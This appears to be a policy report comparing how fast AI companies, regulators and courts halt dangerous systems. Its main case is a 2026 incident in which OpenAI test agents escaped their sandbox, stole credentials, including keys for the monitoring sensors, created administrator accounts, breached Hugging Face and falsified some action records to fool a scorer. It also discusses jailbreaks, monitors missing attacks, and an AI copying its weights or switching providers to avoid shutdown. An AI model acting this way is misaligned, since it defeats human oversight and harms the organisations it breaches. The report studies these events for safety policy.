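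There was an earlier clue on 10 July, when Hugging Face blocked some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. Websites block bots all the time, so nobody had much reason to look into it.

### What agents did between the alert and the first stop

The 19 July alert was about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The agents carried on for 5 hours and 34 minutes while staff investigated.

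| Time on 19 July | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0 min | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:35 | 4 h 32 min | Agents create a process with special privileges, and soon afterwards gain access to a copy of the machine's disk |
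| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | An agent has taken over part of the test environment that other agents use |
| 17:11 | 5 h 8 min | Agents delete some of what they have created |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve a task in the intended way |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Staff start stopping the test runs |

Most of the listed events came in the last two hours. A stop within two hours of the alert would have prevented all of them, and even a stop after four hours would have prevented the creation of the new administrator account. That account lasted just over eight hours, until staff deleted it at 00:55 on 20 July.

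The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. A more hostile group of agents might have tried to use those credentials to keep responders from seeing what was happening. Waiting for a full diagnosis can therefore give a system time to interfere with the diagnosis.

The agents' progress also left more to repair. In the early hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the software store that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding a whole group of machines, along with its database and storage.

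Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different research model from the earlier ones. They found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents hadn't removed this material, so new agents could continue the work.

### Too slow, or wrong about the warnings?

One reading of the incident is that people were too slow to deal with AI agents. Hugging Face describes an attack at "machine speed", and the times from inside both companies' systems support that reading. The agents got production keys in 26 minutes, broad access to Hugging Face within about a day, and 956 of OpenAI's secrets while OpenAI staff were investigating an alert.

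The other reading is that OpenAI had weeks of warning and misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board and moving through the network, but let the test continue.

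Measured from when agents gained administrator access on 26 June, detection took between 4 and 28 hours. The decision to keep the test running came at least 13 days before the first loss at Hugging Face. Staff assessed the warning in well under that time, so they didn't fail to prevent the break-in because they responded too slowly.

The warning was harder to recognise at the time. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to break into software, so signs of hacking during the test may have looked like normal results. As far as the staff on call could tell, the June activity was also confined to OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

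Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough, either. OpenAI took the software store offline on 5 July and rebuilt it. It also blocked the flaw that the agents had used, removed their shared password and deleted their messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and about three hours after the first new run began, agents were back on the internet by another route. The research model had also been in training while agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI says that the model's training rewarded improvised communication between agents, and deleting the messages didn't change what the model had learned.

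The more serious mistake was therefore restarting the tests before OpenAI understood what had happened. The people who responded on 27 June knew that agents were communicating with each other. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who were in charge of incident response on 5 and 6 July, and were deciding what to repair, didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered.

The second reading better explains why the break-in happened, because OpenAI had enough time to pause the tests until it found out how and why the agents were communicating. The first reading is right about Hugging Face, which had no clear warning of an attack from its own monitoring and only minutes to prevent the first losses. By then, only automatic defences could have prevented those losses.

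### Whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the text that models write while working through a problem. The company claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would then have come by about 04:38 on 10 July, at most two days and five hours after agents reached the internet.

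A day would probably have given staff enough time to act. On 19 July they took 5 hours and 34 minutes from alert to first stop, and at that speed they would have had more than 18 hours left. But they would also have had to decide to stop, and the alert of 27 June shows that they might not have. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes, which addresses that decision more directly than earlier detection does.

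The agents' behaviour partly supports OpenAI's claim. They openly discussed the attack in their chains of thought, including that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but these falsifications were small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The researchers found very little reasoning about hiding from people. None of the agents they studied tried to warn a person, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on the agents to report each other.

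OpenAI made its claim after studying the incident and improving its methods for finding this kind of behaviour. Success on a known case can't show how well the system would detect a different incident, or how often it would wake staff for harmless activity. The system would also be less useful against agents that left their plans out of their chains of thought.

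## How quickly companies stop their own systems

In July 2026 OpenAI took more than a week to notice a problem, hours to stop the test, and days to shut down the models involved. Other companies' response times vary just as widely, partly because different steps require different people. An engineer can end a process alone, but executives usually have to decide whether to pause a product or a training run, and cutting off a customer can involve contracts and lawyers.

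### Ending a process

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Deciding to use tools like this usually takes longer than stopping the agent with them.

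In August 2026 OpenAI announced a time limit for that decision. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or test, according to Fortune (2026).

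The two limits add up to an hour, not counting any time before the monitoring system detects the activity or the time the pause itself takes. At 80 tokens per second, one agent can generate 288,000 tokens in an hour, more than ten times what GPT-6 Astra used on an average test task.

The new rule requires staff to show that an alarm is false before they can let a test continue. On 27 June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The alarm was real, so under the new rule they would have had to pause it. After the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets.

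This monitoring applies when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. For Astra models, it also covers all other tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent asked a test question and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped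 it manually.

The alert came well within OpenAI's target, but the run was not stopped until about two hours after the 30-minute limit. Staff may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, and if so, having one slowed the response. The time from alert to stop was still less than half the 5 hours and 34 minutes it took on 19 July. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because staff in September had a single run to stop and already knew what such an escape could lead to.

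### Pausing a product or a training run

The table gives times for six pauses and withdrawals. The clocks start at different events, so the durations don't rank the companies by speed.

| Action | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update | The update reaches all users (25 April 2025) | OpenAI finishes restoring the old version (29 April) | About 4 days |
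| xAI reverses a change to its chatbot Grok | The change goes live (7 July 2025) | xAI removes it (8 July) | 16 h |
| Anthropic withdraws Claude Fable 5 | A government order arrives (12 June 2026, 17:21 Eastern time) | Users have lost access (about 22:00) | About 4 h 40 min |
| Anthropic halts external tests of its models' hacking abilities | An agent first breaches a real organisation during a test (April 2026) | The halt begins (23 July) | 12 to 16 weeks |
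| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | A monitoring tool raises an alert (19 July 2026) | The pause begins (late July) | Up to 12 days |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | An agent reaches the chatbot (20 September 2026) | OpenAI announces the pause (25 September) | At most 5 days |

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, even about bad ideas. OpenAI watched users' reactions for two days, then changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measured results looked good.

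After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates this pause to late July, but OpenAI didn't announce it until 18 August, when its largest planned run was still on hold.

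In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run within about three hours but took up to five days to pause its other work. It had considered the other work safe partly because it assumed the model couldn't reach the internet. Once one agent had reached the internet, agents in other runs might have been able to do so the same way. The decision to pause may have come before the announcement, so five days is an upper limit.

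OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system against more simulated attacks. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company won't resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI plans to start a new run instead.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

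Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, on 9 June 2026. It considered Mythos 5 itself too good at hacking for general release. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

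| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 13:00 | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models offline |
| 12 June, 14:30 | The deadline passes with the models still online |
| 12 June, 17:21 | Anthropic receives an export control order |
| 12 June, about 20:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, about 22:00 | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
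| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the US, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

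Accounts differ on how long the government had tried to persuade Anthropic. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early on Friday 12 June. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without any earlier communication. Either way, Anthropic let a 90-minute deadline pass but complied with a legal order in under five hours.

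The technical work probably took less than those 4 hours and 40 minutes, because Anthropic's leaders were still arguing their case to the government after learning that it would impose the controls. The time of the status announcement comes from copies kept by Pulsetic (*We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and IsDown.

Anthropic also needed help from the cloud providers that resell its models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. If the notice's time is in UTC, Amazon posted it at 21:26 Eastern time, about half an hour after Anthropic's announcement. A company that sells a model through several others may therefore be unable to switch it off completely until the slowest of them acts.

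People still disagree about whether the jailbreak justified a shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack Amazon had demonstrated. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

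Anthropic then trained a new automatic filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. Switching the models off had taken less than five hours.

### Why executives hesitate

Executives who stop a product can't be sure when they will be able to restart it. A shutdown costs revenue from the first hour, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. These incentives don't prove that money delayed Anthropic's decision, since its leaders also thought the government was wrong about the danger.

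Pausing an unreleased model doesn't take anything away from customers, but a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, even if the whole industry shares the risk. When OpenAI described its pause in August, Anthropic said that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Judging the danger also takes time. AI companies have no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, so Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. A shared scale might have shortened Friday's argument, though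 the two sides could still have disagreed about the score.

Staff may also not know who is allowed to stop a system. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI promises to clarify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. Staff on call at a weekend will probably act sooner if they already have permission than if they have to find an executive first.

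Companies can stop a system more easily when users have another one to switch to. OpenAI could return ChatGPT users to the earlier version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic's other models stayed online while Fable 5 was unavailable. Clear conditions for restarting also help, because executives then know what must happen before they can end the pause. Before OpenAI redeployed one internal model, it added new safeguards and tested them by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

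### Cutting off a customer

A company that rents out computing power or sells access to a model can stop a customer's agents by closing the customer's account. Some of the best-documented cut-offs arose from political or commercial disputes, not rogue agents, but they show how much warning suppliers give.

| Supplier and customer | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and the social network Parler | Amazon gives notice (9 January 2021) | The suspension takes effect (end of 10 January) | Just over a day |
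| Anthropic and the programming tool Windsurf | Anthropic gives notice (about the end of May 2025) | Anthropic cuts most of Windsurf's direct access to its models (early June) | Under 5 days |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit | The Guardian reports that the unit stores intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud (6 August 2025) | Microsoft announces that it has disabled some of the unit's services (25 September) | 50 days |

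Amazon notified Parler after weeks of complaints about violent posts, so its full response took much longer than a day. Microsoft took 50 days because it first investigated the report. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article.

Advance notice that an account will be closed gives an honest customer time to find another supplier, but it would also give an AI agent time to copy its weights elsewhere. Copying a terabyte of weights at 10 gigabits per second takes just over 13 minutes. Amazon's standard cloud contract requires Amazon to give at least 30 days' notice before closing an account without a specific reason, but lets it suspend an account immediately if the account poses a security risk.

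A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had also "quickly" ended a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos after US officials asked it to in spring 2026. The source gave no exact time, so the case shows only that such requests can work without a court order.

A supplier also has to know which accounts to close. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used access keys belonging to ordinary users. Closing those users' accounts would have cut off innocent people, and the agents could have switched to other stolen keys. In this kind of attack, a supplier may be able to close an account within minutes but still take days to find the right ones.

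### When discovery takes months

The longest delays come before anyone decides to stop a system. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems months earlier.

| Incident | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents breach three organisations during tests | The first breach (April 2026) | Anthropic discloses the breaches (30 July) | 3 to 4 months |
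| Google's agents cause breaches during tests | The breaches begin (May 2026) | Google confirms them (September) | 3 to 5 months |
| An OpenAI agent gets past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal | The access (18 June 2026) | Australia's government receives a report of it (10 September) | 84 days |

The companies may have discovered these incidents some time before disclosing them, so the durations are upper limits on how long detection took. The difference hardly matters to a victim that hasn't noticed the break-in, because it won't know to change its passwords or check its records until somebody tells it.

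In the Medicare case, OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. But Australia's government didn't learn of the access for 84 days, about 800 times as long as the two and a half hours between alert and stop on 20 September. Being able to stop the agent instantly after an alert wouldn't have helped on 18 June, when nobody responded to the agent.

Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of further incidents since the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders have found signs of others. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the chatbot incident.

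The detection within 15 minutes on 20 September shows that monitoring can be much faster than these cases suggest, at least for work that a company watches closely. But monitoring misses some misbehaviour entirely. For a risk report on its older model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the system caught eight of them every time and missed half of them every time. Anthropic could respond to an attack that its monitoring missed only after a victim or another outsider noticed it.

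## How quickly regulators and courts act

When a company doesn't stop its own system, a regulator or a court may be able to order it to. Some authorities have done this within a day of learning about a danger, while others have investigated for years. How fast they act depends largely on what they must establish first. For an emergency order, they usually need good reason to believe there is a serious risk, and they can lift the order if they are wrong. To close an investigation, they have to work out what happened, hear the company's defence and write a decision that will survive an appeal.

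The table gives the response times for five emergency orders. The US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX appears twice because its response time depends on which crash it is measured from.

| Order | Clock starts | Date of order | Order takes effect | Start to order | Order to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US grounding of the 737 MAX | First crash (29 October 2018) | 13 March 2019 | Aircraft in flight land | 136 days | Hours |
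| US grounding of the 737 MAX | Second crash (10 March 2019) | 13 March 2019 | Aircraft in flight land | 3 days 13 h | Hours |
| California's suspension of Cruise | A driverless car drags a pedestrian (2 October 2023) | 24 October 2023 | Cruise pauses its driverless cars in San Francisco | 22 days | Same day |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | A fault exposes users' data (20 March 2023) | 30 March 2023 | OpenAI blocks users in Italy | 10 days | 1 day |
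| Italy's order against DeepSeek | The regulator asks for information (28 January 2025) | 30 January 2025 | No clear compliance | 2 days | Unknown |
| US directive on SolarWinds software | The attack becomes public (13 December 2020) | 13 December 2020 | Deadline for agencies to report that they have disconnected it | Hours | Less than a day |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. US law already allowed the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to issue immediately effective orders in a safety emergency. The FAA used this power to issue its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

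At 18:10 on 12 March, the FAA's acting head said that a review of the available data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021). The agency announced the grounding at 15:00 the next day. Investigators had found new evidence in the wreckage which, together with improved satellite data, suggested that the two crashes might have the same cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, so the order took full effect within hours.

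Other regulators acted on less evidence. China's regulator told airlines to stop flying the aircraft by 18:00 Beijing time on 11 March, about 28 hours after the second crash. By the time the FAA acted, more than 40 countries had grounded it, including every member of the European Union, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. Canada had joined them only hours earlier (Miller and Gillies, 2019). The FAA waited for evidence that the aircraft might be unsafe, whereas these countries grounded it until it could be shown to be safe. The FAA's decision to wait accounts for most of the 57 hours between the Chinese deadline and the American order.

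On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft's software force it into a dive, according to Business Jet Traveler. The directive also told pilots how to respond. In December the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software.

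The FAA had 132 days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash to prevent a second, but it took 136 days to ground the fleet. It could have done so on any of those days, so the delay came from its judgement of the risk, not from the procedure.

The FAA had reacted in much the same way before. It grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 because of battery problems, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The order came nine days after a battery fire in Boston, but only about a day after a second incident, in Japan.

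Making the 737 MAX safe took far longer than grounding it. The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, 616 days after issuing it, and airlines still had to modify their aircraft and retrain pilots before flying them again.

### What California didn't know about Cruise

At 21:29 on 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

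On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites existing rules that allow immediate suspension when a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to the public. In response, Cruise paused its driverless cars in San Francisco (ITS International, *Cruise 'pauses' driverless operations in San Francisco*, 2023). Within days it grounded its entire fleet, including cars in other states (Fortune, 2023).

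For most of the 22 days before the order, the department lacked important information. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise's owners, and Cruise (2024) published the findings. At 03:45 on 3 October, a Cruise manager told colleagues online that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. In the meeting with the department, Cruise tried to play a video of the whole accident over a poor internet connection and never mentioned the dragging.

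The department received the full video ten days later, and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel didn't find that employees had set out to mislead officials. They had expected officials to see the dragging in the video without being told about it, and their managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the whole accident.

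The department suspended the permits 11 days after it got the full video. Its power to act immediately was of little use while it relied on the company to tell it what had happened. Regulators of AI companies are in a similar position, because the companies hold the logs of what their agents did.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial credit card details. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, signed an urgent order restricting OpenAI's use of data from people in Italy. The order also covered problems that predated the fault, such as the lack of any check on users' ages. The authority's final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), recounts the case.

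The president could act alone because Italian rules let the board vote afterwards. According to Il Foglio (2023), the order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month. The board confirmed it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). By then ChatGPT had been offline in Italy for a week. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that OpenAI had blocked Italian users on 31 March and told the authority it was willing to cooperate.

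On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes, most of them by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met that deadline, and restored the service. The investigation continued until 2 November 2024, when the authority decided to fine the company €15 million. That decision came 593 days after the fault, compared with 11 days for the block.

The block worked only partly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and found that Italians' output fell by about half for the first two working days. It then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

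The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in January 2025. On 28 January it asked for information about the company's use of personal data. The two firms behind DeepSeek's service replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the authority issued an urgent order restricting their use of Italians' data.

This order came more quickly than the one against ChatGPT but probably achieved less. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but news reports said people could still use the website. Anyone had also been able to download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model since 20 January, and an order to the company couldn't recall copies people already had. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate because it wanted to do business in Europe, whereas DeepSeek denied that the authority had any power over it.

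### An emergency directive for US government networks

On Sunday 13 December 2020, the public learned that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations use to manage their networks. The same day, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, directed federal civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions immediately. The agencies had until noon on Monday to report that they had done so, though some may have missed that deadline.

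CISA could set such a short deadline because the law already let it give emergency instructions to these agencies, which had no commercial reason to resist. The directive didn't bind private companies, many of which also used Orion.

The malicious updates had been available since March, so the attackers would still have had about nine months even if every agency had disconnected Orion within minutes of the directive. Measured from the first malicious update, the response was one of the slowest, although the directive was the fastest order in the table.

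### The first steps under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act took more than three years to pass and is one of the few laws that give a regulator direct power over the most capable AI models. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't investigate companies, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained these powers.

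The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and fine companies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine under these rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

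The table counts the days from 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | 15 |
| 2 August | The enforcement powers begin | 17 |
| 24 or 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 39 or 44 |
| 9 October | The Commission names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients | 85 |
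| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions about the incidents | 113 |
| 24 November | The Commission is still gathering information | 131 |

OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In its formal requests in August, the Commission asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already in use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies also received requests about their training data. The Commission had at first refused to name any recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

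Mondaq dates the August requests to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and says they were titled "Simple request for information". His date seems more likely, because he represents companies that the rules cover, and 29 August was a Saturday. The requests' title doesn't show whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, a company may decline a "simple" request about certain AI systems, but requests about general-purpose models fall under a separate article, which lets the Commission require documents.

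In November, the Commission asked more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

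If the AI Office finds the answers inadequate, it can test the models itself, then require companies to change or withdraw them, and fine companies that refuse. Uuk describes an open letter from three organisations, with supporters including Stuart Russell, that urges the EU to take all of these steps.

A company might dispute whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and lawyers disagree on the answer, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks that stem from their development, and a few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,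 which OpenAI offers to customers. If the Commission's power is uncertain, it may take longer to prepare an order, since a company could challenge the order in court.

The 131 days don't measure how long the AI Office would need to stop a dangerous model, because the Commission was investigating a past incident. OpenAI had shut down the models involved by 29 July, before the enforcement powers began, so an emergency order would have had nothing to stop. Investigations in the other cases took longer. The Commission had not yet used its new powers in an emergency.

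### Urgent court orders

When no regulator has the necessary authority, someone has to ask a judge. The Brown University white paper describes a scenario in which this is needed to cut off electricity to an escaped AI system.

A temporary restraining order, one of the two main tools judges have for acting before a trial, can take effect before the other side has had a chance to respond. To get one without warning the other side, an applicant in a US federal court must give sworn facts showing that irreparable harm would happen before the judge could hear both sides. The applicant's lawyer must also explain why the other side should not be warned, for example because a criminal would move the evidence. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for up to 14 more.

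A preliminary injunction lasts longer, usually until the case ends, but the judge must first give the other side notice and a chance to argue. The applicant has to show that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

| Type of order | Whom the judge hears | Time to obtain it | How long it lasts |
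|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | The applicant, and sometimes the other side | Often hours or days after the request | Up to 14 days, or 28 with an extension |
| Preliminary injunction | Both sides | Usually weeks or months after the request | Usually until the case ends |
| Judgment after a trial | Both sides, with full evidence | A median of nearly three years from filing to trial in US federal civil cases | Often permanent |

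Only the last of these times comes from regular court statistics, which cover whole cases but not urgent orders. Under court rules, a judge who issues a restraining order without hearing the other side normally has at most 28 days to hold a hearing and decide on a preliminary injunction.

### Microsoft's case against TrickBot

TrickBot was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Its operators had infected more than a million devices since 2016 and let other criminals use them, including gangs that demanded ransoms. On 6 October 2020, after investigating the network for months, Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia for an order, without warning the operators, whom it couldn't name.

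By 12 October Microsoft had obtained the order and announced that it had begun cutting off the botnet. The order let Microsoft and its partners disable the servers that sent instructions to infected computers. They could do this through the companies that hosted the servers, without finding the criminals or getting their cooperation.

The operators responded by setting up replacement servers. Microsoft had initially identified 69 servers, and it found 59 new ones over the following days. By 18 October, 12 days after the filing, it had taken 120 of the 128 offline. These included 58 of the 59 new ones, which suggests that its partners were responding quickly by then. Most of the servers still running were ordinary internet-connected devices whose owners probably didn't know about the infection.

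TrickBot still survived, and its operators kept using it in some form until early 2022. The case is a good guide to how fast a well-prepared company can get a court order and have hosting companies carry it out. But 12 days greatly understates the response time, because it leaves out the months of investigation and the four years the botnet had already been active.

### Brazil's block of X

In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X nationwide. The dispute began in April, when X's owner, Elon Musk, objected to orders to suspend accounts that the court accused of spreading disinformation. X closed its Brazilian office in August, leaving no legal representative to receive the court's orders.

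| Date in 2024, Brasília time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August, evening | Justice Alexandre de Moraes gives X 24 hours to name a representative |
| 29 August, evening | The deadline passes |
| 30 August, afternoon | Moraes orders the block |
| 31 August, from about midnight | Network operators start cutting off access |
| 18 September | Many people can reach X again after it changes network provider |
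| By 20 September | Operators have restored the block |
| 8 October | Moraes lifts the block after X names a representative and pays its fines |

The block began a little over two days after the ultimatum and within about half a day of the order. The telecommunications regulator passed the order to network operators, who could carry it out without X's cooperation. Brazil has around 20,000 operators, but a few large ones serve many of the country's users, so the block affected many people as soon as those companies applied it. The satellite internet provider Starlink, which Musk also controls, refused at first but agreed on 3 September.

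X became available again on 18 September when it changed its network provider, though it said the restoration was unintentional. Restoring the block took one to two days and required help from the new provider. X was a single, well-known service, and its users noticed its return immediately. An AI system trying to stay online might change providers more often and attract less attention.

### What makes an order fast

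All of these authorities used powers they already had. By contrast, the Commission couldn't yet enforce its rules for AI models when the break-in happened, although they had applied for almost a year. A power also has to fit the emergency. The US government stopped Claude Fable 5 with export controls, which it could impose immediately but which weren't designed for switching off an AI model.

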